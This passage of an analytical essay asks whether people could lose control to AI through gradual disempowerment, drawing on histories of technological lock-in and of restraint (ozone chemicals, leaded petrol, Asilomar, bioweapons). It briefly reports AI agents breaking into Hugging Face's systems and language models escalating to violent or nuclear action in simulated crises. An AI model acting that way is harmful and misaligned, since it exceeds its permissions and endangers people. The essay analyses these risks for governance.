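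Jedlička accepts that the conflict might come too late or that the public might lose it. He thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for years before unrest broke out, and that a government which suppressed the unrest might delay change for decades or prevent it permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that doesn't guarantee that they will escape one involving machines more capable than themselves. His argument gives good reason to doubt that people would lose control without open conflict, but much weaker reason to think they would keep it.

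Votes may hold their value longer than labour, because people can vote even if no one will employ them. Narayanan already saw a political backlash against AI in mid-2026 and thought it could grow. If voters acted on that backlash while strikes still hurt employers, they could put limits on AI into law. Those limits could outlast workers' bargaining power if officials kept enforcing them and companies didn't persuade a later government to repeal them.

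## How technologies become hard to reverse

Early limits on AI matter more if a technology becomes harder to change once people have built their work around it. Historians and economists have studied how this happens with power grids, railways, reactors and keyboards. None of these can act autonomously, so they are a fairly clean test of whether people can lose control of a technology that doesn't.

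A technology can be under human control in principle and still be very hard to change. Many historians doubt that technology has ever outrun human control. In *Technology and History*, Melvin Kranzberg calls the idea one of the intellectual clichés of the time and blames Langdon Winner, among others, which is a little unfair.

### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes wrote about technological momentum. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) attributes this momentum to engineers who have learned one way of solving the field's problems, factories that have tooled up to make its special parts, and investors and banks whose finances depend on the equipment.

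In electric power, these commitments built up in stages. Hughes's account, quoted at length in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000), begins with manufacturers who had invested in plants and machinery. Schools then taught the new technology, research institutes studied its problems, and a growing number of engineers, managers and skilled workers built their careers on it. Regulators add to the momentum when they write safety rules around the existing equipment, and so do households when they buy appliances that run on the local current. The system can then last without anyone conspiring to protect it, because replacing it would require thousands of people to give up something they have paid for or spent years learning.

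Hughes illustrated this result with the American car. He told American Heritage in *We Get the Technology We Deserve* that manufacturers designed big cars for the cheap fuel of the 1930s, and Americans were still driving big cars decades later, when oil was much less plentiful. He called this the burden of technological history, meaning that people have to live with equipment that others designed for different purposes.

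He didn't conclude that technology was out of control. In Victorian England, small-town councils delayed large electric networks for years, because a regional system didn't suit a country that valued its local governments. But the councils acted before these networks had many engineers, suppliers or customers to defend them.

Uekötter (2022), in *Let's Talk about Momentum*, quotes Hughes's later remark that momentum "is not irresistible", but finds the concept nearly circular, since growth produces momentum and momentum produces more growth. The objection is fair whenever a historian infers momentum from a system's continued growth. One could avoid this circularity by first counting trained staff, unpaid loans and dependent suppliers, then checking whether systems with more of these change course less often. Case histories can provide only part of the evidence for this comparison, because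 they mostly cover systems that grew.

Uekötter focuses on what happens when a system stops. A power company that loses its market loses money, but if the flow of food stops, people starve. The world produces more than 750 million tons of wheat and 500 million tons of rice a year, and Uekötter suggests that once people have to keep such flows going, it may be futile to ask who is controlling whom.

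People can depend on a system completely and still steer it. They can't give up modern farming, for example, but farmers still change which crops they grow, and governments still change which pesticides they allow.

### A fuel works in search of a customer

Hughes first set out the idea in a 1969 article on the German hydrogenation industry between 1898 and 1933. Hydrogenation combines a substance with hydrogen, in this case under very high pressure. The chemical company BASF began making ammonia this way in 1913, as a raw material for fertiliser and, during the First World War, for explosives. BASF opened a second large works at Leuna in 1917.

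A year later the war was over. BASF still had the compressors, and its chemists and engineers knew as much as anyone about high-pressure reactions, so the company looked for something else to make. It started producing methanol in 1923, then turned to coal. Friedrich Bergius, a chemist in Hanover, had patented a way of making liquid fuel from coal and hydrogen, and the BASF chemist Matthias Pier worked out how to do it on an industrial scale. According to BASF's *Kohlehydrierung*, the first tank car of the resulting petrol left Leuna in 1927. Each step made sense for a company that already had the equipment and expertise.

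By this time BASF had merged with other chemical companies to form IG Farben. The new fuel would be profitable only if oil became scarce and expensive. Instead, oil companies found large new fields, the Depression cut demand, and imported petrol became far cheaper than Leuna's. Farben could either write off a huge investment or find a buyer that wanted German petrol at almost any price.

The Nazi government was such a buyer, wanting large stocks of fuel "at any cost" for a future war, according to *Synthetic Fuels*, an article in ETHW, an online history of engineering. In December 1933 the government guaranteed Farben a price that covered its costs and a profit, and Farben agreed to expand production. Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the hydrogenation works with keeping Germany fighting in the Second World War.

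In Hughes's account, the momentum of hydrogenation helped draw Farben towards the Nazi regime. The historian Peter Hayes calls Hughes's article excellent and path-breaking but thinks his own later research supersedes it. In *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, Hayes compares two of Farben's leading executives, who admired each other and shared the same technical interests. Bosch opposed the Nazis, while Krauch went to work on their economic plans. If hydrogenation had dictated the company's politics, it should have pushed both men the same way. Hayes nevertheless concludes that Bosch laid the basis on which the Nazis recruited Krauch and the German chemical industry. He also cites evidence that Farben had not recovered its costs by 1945, despite its alliance with the regime.

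Bosch lost control of what he had built, in the sense that it came to serve a government he opposed. The regime gained that control and had definite goals for it. Momentum helps explain why selling to the government looked better than closing the works, but not why the government wanted a war.

### How a small lead can settle a market

Farben kept going partly because of the money it had already spent. A technology can also become entrenched through the choices of many people who have each spent very little. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how this can happen using a model of two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Users choose between them one at a time, and each choice is permanent.

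Suppose there are two equally common types of user, R and S. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* have adopted B, the next user values the technologies as follows.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| **Type R user** | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| **Type S user** | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first, R users choose A and S users choose B. An S user's payoff is 8 + 0.1*a* from A and 10 + 0.1*b* from B, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of users each already has, so S users also choose A once it is 20 users ahead (if ties go to the leader). From then on everybody chooses A, and its lead can only grow. B locks in the market in the same way if it gets 20 users ahead first.

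Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. From a lead of *d*, lock-in takes another 400 − *d*² arrivals on average. This formula gives zero at a lead of 20, where lock-in occurs. Its value also falls by an average of one with each arrival, because the mean of 400 − (*d* + 1)² and 400 − (*d* − 1)² is 399 − *d*². When the two technologies start level, *d* is zero, so lock-in takes 400 adopters on average.

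Neither technology is better overall in this example, and which one wins depends on chance. A's chance of winning from a lead of *d* is (20 + *d*)/40, so if the first ten adopters happen to be R users, its chance rises from 50% to 75%. Without the bonus of 0.1 per adopter, R users would keep choosing A and S users B, each technology would end up with about half the market, and the first ten adopters would hardly matter. Economists call a process path-dependent when early events can affect the final result. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur stressed that such events do not always average out.

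The worse technology can also win. Suppose each adopter still adds 0.1 to A's value but 0.2 to B's. If A happens to get 40 of the first 50 users, both technologies are worth 12 to an S user. If users choose the more popular technology when the two are tied, everyone chooses A from then on. By the time A has 1,000 users, it is worth 110 to an R user. B would be worth 208 to that user if it had as many, but it has only ten, so it is worth 10.

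A government that wants to change the outcome can do so cheaply only at the start. In the original example, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next S user to choose B when A is 25 users ahead, but the subsidy has to exceed 98 when A is 1,000 ahead. The Collingridge dilemma is that early on, when changing the outcome is cheap, nobody knows whether A will prove harmful. Expectations can make the problem worse, because S users who think A will win may adopt it before it has a lead of 20, which helps it win.

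Arthur's working paper took six years and 14 rewrites to get published, according to IIASA, the research institute that issued it. Its logic is now uncontroversial. Economists have argued much more about whether real markets get stuck with a worse technology.

### Reactors, cars and keyboards

Most of the world's nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, although gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate in the early years. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees with a 1990 study by the economist Robin Cowan that the choice owed a lot to factors other than the technology itself. The US Navy had developed light-water reactors for its submarines under Admiral Hyman Rickover, so when power companies began to buy reactors, manufacturers had more experience with light water than with anything else. Each new order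 added to that experience. Hughes admired Rickover as a rebel who had to set up his own organisation because the Navy's existing ones couldn't adapt to a nuclear submarine. Rickover escaped the momentum of those organisations, but his work helped lock later reactor buyers into light water.

Cowan reported that light-water reactors were widely considered inferior to their rivals. Their inferiority is hard to prove because nobody knows how good gas-cooled reactors would have become with as much money and practice. The lock-in affected which reactor a country bought, but a country could still choose not to build any.

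THORP, a British plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, is a more worrying case. *Entrapment in large technology systems* accepts that big projects need firm commitments from financiers and the state, because nobody would take the risk without them. But the same commitments can keep a poor technology going long after its backers should have abandoned it, especially if the producer and the state are so close that neither markets nor democratic processes work properly. The paper recommends paying much more attention to keeping such decisions reversible. THORP opened in 1994 and stopped reprocessing in 2018, so this entrapment did end, but late.

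Unruh's history of fossil fuels combines Arthur's mechanism with Hughes's. Unruh says that in 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising replacement for the horse because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was very cheap because it was a by-product of making kerosene. Chance also helped petrol cars when horse troughs closed, which deprived steam cars of a supply of water, and when a race in 1895 led the manufacturer Ransom Olds to switch to petrol engines. Mass production then lowered the price of petrol cars, and the makers of steam and electric cars went out of business.

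Institutions grew up around the car. YMCAs and automobile clubs trained mechanics, universities set up departments of highway engineering, and car workers formed a union. The American lobby for new roads included the Portland Cement Association, the Rubber Association of America and the National Paving Brick Association. Companies also funded nearly 90% of American investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own cash flow, so they tended to reinvest profits from existing technologies in those same technologies.

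Unruh argues that this combination of technology and institutions keeps out alternatives that would cut both carbon emissions and costs. A British government study in 1980 found cost-effective ways to cut energy use per unit of national output by 20%. Ten years later, after Britain had made those savings, a second study found ways to save another 20%. Economists who assume efficient markets reply that if the savings were real, companies would already have made them, so the engineers must have overlooked some cost.

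The same argument arose over the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David presented it as a case of a market locked into an inferior standard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Wartime tests by the US Navy had suggested that typists who switched to a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak, would repay the cost of retraining within about ten days of full-time work.

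In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than QWERTY and found it weak. The Navy tests were badly designed, and Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. In a 1956 study for the federal government, typists who had switched to Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received the same amount of extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a change is worth more than it costs, somebody can make money by organising it. A typewriter company could have retrained typists free of charge and shared in the savings. None did so on any scale, which suggests there was little to gain.

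Their criticism makes the keyboard a poor example of harmful lock-in, but it applies less to fossil fuels. Much of the harm from burning coal and oil falls on people who take no part in the sale, many of them not yet born, and no company can charge them for what they would gain from a change. Lock-in can therefore persist even when people know it is harmful, if those who would benefit from a change can't pay those who would have to make it.

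Writers also disagree about how permanent lock-in is. According to Simon Fraser University's *Momentum*, path dependence means there is no way back to the rejected alternatives. Unruh describes carbon lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and argued in a sequel (2002) that escaping it might take outside forces. Later events support Unruh's view. Electric cars lost to petrol cars a century ago, but after years of subsidies and falling battery prices, they made up about a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* adds the phases named in its title to Hughes's account, which had mostly followed systems as they grew.

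### Two days in 1886

Railways in the American South once ran mostly on tracks five feet wide, three and a half inches wider than the usual gauge in the North. To carry goods between the regions, railways had to move them to another train or fit the wagons with different wheels. As *Path Dependence* explains, a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more of the lines it connects with adopt it. A southern railway that switched to the northern gauge alone would have joined the northern network but lost its connections with neighbouring southern lines.

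Suppose 20 southern railways share a gauge that differs from the North's. Each gains 1 from every other southern line that shares its gauge and would gain 5 from matching the North. Changing gauge costs 3. A railway that changes alone gains 5, pays 3 and loses the 19 it gained from sharing a gauge with the other southern lines, so it is 17 worse off. If all 20 change together, each keeps that 19 and ends up 2 better off.

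Early in 1886 the railway companies agreed on a date to change gauge together, and their crews prepared for months by altering rolling stock and driving new spikes. On 31 May and 1 June, workers moved one rail three inches inward along more than 11,000 miles of track. The new gauge was still half an inch wider than the northern one, which was close enough for trains to run on both.

A few dozen railway companies could agree to change gauge because they already worked together as a cartel and everyone knew which gauge to adopt. Millions of typists would find it much harder to agree on a keyboard. The railways also lost very little by changing, since drivers and signalmen could go back to their old jobs the same week.

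Coordination of this kind wouldn't help the minister in the benefits office, who can order the change alone but no longer has the caseworkers. Arthur's model doesn't include her problem, because it assumes the rejected technology stays available and as good as it was at the start. In a second model, again with invented numbers, A could stand for AI and B for skilled people. Each adoption of A would lower B's value by 0.01, as some of those people retire without successors. After 200 adoptions, B's basic value to an S user would have fallen from 10 to 8, the same as A's. Until then, S users would gain if everyone went back together, but after further adoptions even a perfectly organised return would leave them worse off, at least until somebody had trained new people.

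### What AI would have to add

In the historical cases, people mostly kept setting the goals and checking the results, even when they couldn't easily stop using a technology. The southern gauge made it hard for a railway to choose its own track width, but people still decided where the trains went. Lock-in to AI would become a loss of control if AI also chose the goals and judged the results.

An AI system could become hard to reverse through ordinary assignments. A minister might at first use one only to apply the rules for welfare benefits, which she can change whenever she likes. Later she asks it to draft new rules, forecast their effects and report on how well they worked. She still signs every change, but everything she knows about the alternatives now comes from the system she might want to replace. If she also has no staff who could work without it, she can't easily set a different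 goal, check the results or stop using it.

AI could also change where a technology's momentum comes from. In the electric systems Hughes studied, it came largely from people, such as engineers with careers to protect. Some of them could resist change, but the system needed each generation to keep working and train the next, so people could also change it by learning something else or refusing to cooperate. A system that AI designs, repairs and runs would need much less of that cooperation, but it might not be harder to shut down. An industry with no workers has no union to defend it, and politicians might find it easier to close than a car factory. The main obstacle would be its owners and the people who rely on its services.

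Dependence on an AI vendor is close to Arthur's model. A popular vendor attracts consultants, add-on software and staff who already know its products, all of which make it more attractive to the next customer. But a firm that can't leave its vendor has lost control to another company run by people, which is power concentration rather than AI escaping human control. The choice between vendors also leaves open whether a firm uses AI at all, just as the choice between reactors left open whether to use nuclear power.

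Stored data can also make an AI system hard to replace. A company that has spent two years correcting a system and feeding it internal records would have to repeat some of that work elsewhere, even if no other company used the same product. BASF's skills and equipment kept it in high-pressure chemistry in a similar way. Dependence on stored data is one of the easier problems to fix, because a law or contract can require vendors to hand data over in a usable form. AI can also make moving cheaper by converting records and rewriting software, although this mainly helps a firm switching to another AI system.

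AI agents built into everyday work most resemble the benefits office. If one agent reads invoices, a second checks them against orders and a third pays them, a replacement for any one of them has to produce exactly the output the others need. Replacing an agent gets harder once the people who designed the process have left. The same problem could arise between firms. If most suppliers' agents negotiated prices and delivery dates with customers' agents in seconds, a firm that used human buyers would be like a railway with the wrong gauge. It would lose business simply because it was awkward to deal with, without rivals having to attack or undercut it as they do in Dafoe's account of competition.

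The firms' owners and managers would have set all this up themselves. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans. The criticism is fair for the agents that companies use today. When Klarna changed its mind, it could still find people who knew the job. But if all the firms in an industry had used agents for 20 years, they could agree on a date to go back, as the railways did, and still find nobody who could do the work.

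## When societies have steered or abandoned a technology

People have nevertheless given up or restricted technologies that large industries depended on. Examples include chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, lead in petrol, early genetic engineering, cars in Dutch cities, and biological weapons. Some of these efforts worked well and some came decades late, while the ban on biological weapons helped conceal a huge secret programme.

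### The ozone layer

Chemical companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe coolant for refrigerators, and later sold them for spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers around the world kept making CFCs for other uses. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

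At first the treaty only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it repeatedly as manufacturers developed substitutes. They also restricted trade with countries that didn't join and created a fund to help poorer countries switch. Staying out therefore meant losing customers, whereas in Critch's story of self-running firms the countries with looser rules attract the business.

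The Montreal Protocol covers nearly 100 chemicals, according to UN News (2023). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that countries have phased out more than 99% of the production and consumption of the substances it controls. Laura Revell of the University of Canterbury says in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) that if emissions had continued at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s, they would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century.

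Repairing the ozone layer takes much longer than stopping the cause of the damage. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives expected recovery dates of about 2040 for most of the world and 2066 for the Antarctic. Rising emissions of chemicals used as factory raw materials, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years, though NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, reports that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

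People took 13 years to get from a warning to a treaty, and by then CFCs had been on sale for more than half a century. They regained almost complete control of production, but the ozone layer will not fully recover until nearly 80 years after the treaty.

### Lead in petrol

In 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. Within two years, several workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. The makers suspended sales, but a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

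Serious restrictions took another half-century. American regulators began cutting lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to clean exhaust. Average lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. From 2002 the UN Environment Programme worked with governments and oil companies to end sales of leaded petrol in the countries that still allowed it. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

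People did regain control of lead in road fuel, 98 years after the first sale. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### A pause in genetic engineering

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result back into the bacterium but dropped the experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. A year later, a new method let researchers combine DNA from any two organisms quite easily. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments with such recombinant DNA until they had assessed the dangers.

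Everyone complied with the pause, according to *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study Katja Grace (2015) wrote to see what the episode could teach people worried about AI. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and they ruled out a few experiments entirely. The main incentive to comply was funding, which the US National Institutes of Health made conditional on following the rules. Many scientists also feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Companies followed the rules too, although nothing officially bound them.

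This was the only one of the five cases in which people acted before any harm occurred, and they kept control throughout. But Grace concludes that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, so nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked. One safeguard was a strain of bacteria meant to be unable to survive outside the laboratory, but it was hardier than its designers believed.

Grace describes a thought experiment in which a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. Procedures that make accidents rarer are therefore worth much less when people can't recover from the first one.

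### Dutch streets

Dutch planners spent the 1950s and 1960s making room for cars, as planners did across Western Europe. In 1971 traffic killed 3,264 people in the Netherlands, more than 400 of them children. A journalist who had lost his daughter called for action under the headline "Stop de kindermoord" ("stop the child murder"), and a protest movement took the name. Its members blocked roads and closed streets so that children could play in them. The 1973 oil embargo helped their cause because the government banned driving on several Sundays, which let people see what their streets were like without cars.

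Campaigners and councils then changed the streets. From 1976 Dutch law recognised the *woonerf*, a residential street where drivers must keep to walking pace. The national government paid for trial cycle routes in Tilburg and The Hague, and Delft built a connected network in the 1980s. Traffic killed 675 people in the Netherlands in 2024, about 80% fewer than in 1971. Seat belts, safer cars and better emergency medicine account for some of that fall, and deaths also fell in most other rich countries. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle.

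After some 20 years of rising harm from cars, the Dutch regained partial control over them and can decide street by street what cars may do. They did this without abandoning the car. They owned about 2.5 million cars in 1970 and own about nine million now.

### A treaty without inspectors

Around 1940 the Japanese army killed Chinese civilians with plague and other diseases. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed biological weapons after the Second World War. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs were too unpredictable to add much to a nuclear arsenal, and cheap enough to help weaker enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but did not set up inspections to check that they complied.

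The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme, largely behind an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

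Action came roughly 30 years after the Japanese attacks and restored only partial control. Most members have probably kept their promise, but there is no reliable way to check. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which is mostly about how strong social norms can be, gives the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly ignoring such norms.

### Six conditions

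The cases differ in ways that help explain these results.

| | Ozone chemicals | Leaded petrol | Recombinant DNA | Dutch streets | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible harm** | Yes, from 1985 | Early in factories, late among the public | None | Yes | Rarely, because of secrecy |
| **Available substitute** | Yes, within years | Yes | Safer laboratory methods | Bicycles and public transport | Other weapons |
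| **Few producers** | Yes | Yes | Yes, a small field | Few road-builders, many drivers | Yes, a few states |
| **Checkable compliance** | Yes, by sampling air | Yes, by sampling fuel | Mostly, through funders | Yes, in plain sight | No |
| **Low military value** | Yes | Yes, for cars | Organisers left the subject out | Yes | Americans thought so, Soviets did not |
| **Time to act** | Decades | Decades | Yes, experiments could wait | Decades | Decades |

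Checking compliance seems to matter most when someone has a strong reason to cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again. Air samples helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. The Soviet Union hid a far larger violation for almost two decades. But monitoring has to be maintained, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

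Meeting most of the conditions doesn't guarantee quick action. A handful of companies made the lead additive, anyone could test petrol for it, and engineers knew from the start that alcohol also reduced knocking. Americans still burned leaded petrol for about 50 years before regulators began to cut it.

### AI in late 2026

AI meets one of these conditions reasonably well, the availability of a substitute. In most offices the substitute is the people who used to do the work, and many of them are still available. But skilled people will probably become scarcer over time, whereas CFC substitutes got cheaper as manufacturers gained experience making them, so AI may not meet this condition for long.

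The harm from AI systems is visible in some cases but not in others. People could see within hours what had gone wrong at Starbucks Korea, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems left evidence that an audit eventually found. Gradual loss of control has produced nothing as visible as the ozone hole. The automated benefits office would even report lower costs and faster decisions.

Few companies produce the most capable AI. According to Jedlička, seven technology giants and a handful of other corporations control leading research. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated, since one Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for the machines needed to print them. A government that wanted to slow the development of new models would therefore know which companies to target. Existing models would be much harder to control, because some developers publish theirs for anyone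 to download, and any organisation with a subscription can delegate its decisions to AI. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that, in general, regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop one from spreading.

Compliance is hard to check because AI has no equivalent of the neutron readings that missile inspectors used. Fujimoto and Benz add that research into the inner workings of AI models can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. AI Impacts notes that inspectors can find a large data centre but may struggle to tell whether it is training a new model or updating a search engine. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for AI arms control, and discuss an alternative, confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about their programmes without agreeing to limits.

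AI falls well short of meeting the military condition. Defence contractors already sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how to carry out strikes, and they have formed partnerships to build military tools on leading AI models. But some military uses may be less attractive than they look. In one experiment that Fujimoto and Benz describe, researchers had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Commanders who don't trust AI in a crisis have their own reasons to limit it, much as Nixon's advisers had their own reasons to give up biological weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither government can easily check whether the other complies.

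Whether there is enough time is harder to judge. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so governments have had about four years since AI became widely discussed. Four years after Molina and Rowland's warning, the United States had banned one use of CFCs and the treaty was still nine years away. By that standard governments aren't late. But refrigerators changed little between 1974 and 1978, whereas in four years AI went from answering questions to writing most of the code at the companies that build it. The scientists at Asilomar did act within months, but they all knew one another's field and most depended on a few funding bodies. They were also dealing with experiments already planned, and Grace found little sign that they prepared for anything more than 15 years away.

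### Technologies nobody built

The five cases are part of a larger literature on technological restraint. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, Matthijs Maas (2022) collected dozens of technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, although many had thought them inevitable. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Nuclear-powered aircraft proved risky and expensive. For centuries hardly anyone in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

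*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that restraint of this kind is common. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists in many countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without a treaty to stop them. Even technologies that nobody opposes can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

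The vaccine example also shows that restraint can do a lot of damage. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the reluctance to deliberately infect volunteers in COVID-19 vaccine trials led to between 100,000 and a million deaths and cost at least a trillion dollars. It traces this reluctance partly to the incentives of the ethics boards that approve trials. A board is blamed for approving a trial that goes badly, but hardly anyone blames it for people who die while a vaccine is delayed. The same incentive would make an AI regulator cautious, whether or not caution was the right choice.

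Nuclear power shows how restraint can sustain itself. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and high costs discouraged further construction. This is Arthur's mechanism in reverse, with a technology falling further behind because few people adopt it. Early limits on AI in hospitals or courts might have a similar effect, since companies would get less practice there. Such limits would probably do less to slow AI in general, because developers can improve a model by selling it to other customers, or without selling it at all.

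Maas is careful about applying his cases to AI. Several of the abandoned technologies would have needed many years of work before they earned any money, one institution often controlled the whole project, and public dislike also contributed to their abandonment. AI earns money at every stage, many companies develop it, and Maas thinks public aversion to it is weaker or absent. Few people had come to rely on most of the technologies he lists, so his cases give more reason to hope that people could refuse some future use of AI, such as a company with no human directors, than that they could remove AI from offices that already depend on it.

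### What the lists leave out

Studying only successful cases of restraint leaves out the attempts that failed. In 1899 Germany and other states promised at The Hague not to use projectiles that spread poison gas, but in 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. In 1992 governments agreed to try to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The climate failure is a particular problem for treating the ozone treaty as a model, because many of the same governments tried the same approach on a problem with far more producers and more expensive substitutes.

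A list of successes can also mislead about why they succeeded. Suppose historians find ten successes among 100 attempts, and eight of the ten had a good substitute. If 50 of the 100 attempts had a substitute, the success rate was 16% with one (8 out of 50) and 4% without (2 out of 50), so substitutes seem to help. If 80 of the attempts had one, the rate was 10% either way (8 out of 80 and 2 out of 20), and substitutes made no difference. The list of ten is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether substitutes helped. The evidence for the six conditions in the table has the same weakness, since nobody has counted them across a fair sample of failures.

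Self-governance by private actors appears to be rare. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that somewhat resembled AI development. It suggests such efforts are more likely when the field is small and the risk obvious, especially if the government seems ready to step in. *On Asilomars*, a Stanford Law School blog post by a law professor, counted at least two processes like Asilomar, plus a few contenders.

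Lists of technologies that nobody could stop have the opposite fault. People remember the machine gun, but few have heard of Project Westford, an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. When people hear about an abandoned technology, Maas argues, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that states would have raced to build it if it could. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, he borrows a comparison from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers, perhaps 400 feet tall or more, in what is now Peshawar. Lightning eventually burned them down, so hardly anyone thinks of them alongside Rome's stone monuments.

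Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago rejects that kind of determinism in *Technocalvinism*. The forgotten cases support him, because anyone who claims that valuable technologies always win has to count the valuable ones that lost. But some of those cases are doubtful as well. Maas includes early electric cars, which he says declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Poor batteries and cheap petrol explain at least as much of the decline, and a technology that lost because it was worse isn't evidence of restraint.

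Maas wants historians to include a wide range of societies and then weigh each case on its merits. This seems right for showing that restraint is possible, since one good case is enough. But it can't show how likely restraint is, and neither Maas's list nor Grace's supports putting a percentage on the probability of restraint with AI.

### When the technology does the thinking

One objection to applying this history to AI is that none of these technologies did the thinking for the institutions that restrained it. Hundreds of scientists contribute to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and people at the South Pole send up balloons to measure the ozone directly. But a ministry that relies on AI for its forecasts, drafts and evaluations would have to consult the AI about whether to use less of it.

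The history of leaded petrol resembles this situation more than one might expect. For about 40 years, the leading American authority on lead and health was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. He maintained that the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural and harmless. Officials who asked whether leaded petrol was safe were, in effect, relying on the industry's answer. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, challenged Kehoe in 1965. Patterson had built an exceptionally clean laboratory to measure the age of the Earth, and while building it he had discovered how widespread industrial lead was.

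An institution that has relied on a technology's seller for most of its knowledge can therefore recover, provided that someone outside can still take independent measurements. Patterson could do so because the lead industry had no influence over how geologists dated rocks. Independent scientists could come to rely on AI as well as governments, which would leave fewer outsiders. AI systems from competing companies might catch one another's errors, but less reliably if their developers had trained them in similar ways. The objection is a good reason to keep some people and instruments that can check important results without AI, but it doesn't show that restraint is already impossible, because in 2026 people still make the laws and can get advice from one another.

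The nearest precedent for this kind of loss of control is the spread of cars on Dutch streets. Millions of people had bought cars for sensible reasons, and together they had made it harder to live without one. Councils regained some control without banning cars, even though the cars were working as their drivers wanted. They limited where cars could go and how fast, and paid for alternatives. A government could limit AI in a similar way, for example by letting it sort benefit claims but requiring caseworkers to decide appeals. The Dutch also acted while most adults still knew how to ride a bicycle, so they had to make roads safer but did not have to teach people to cycle again.

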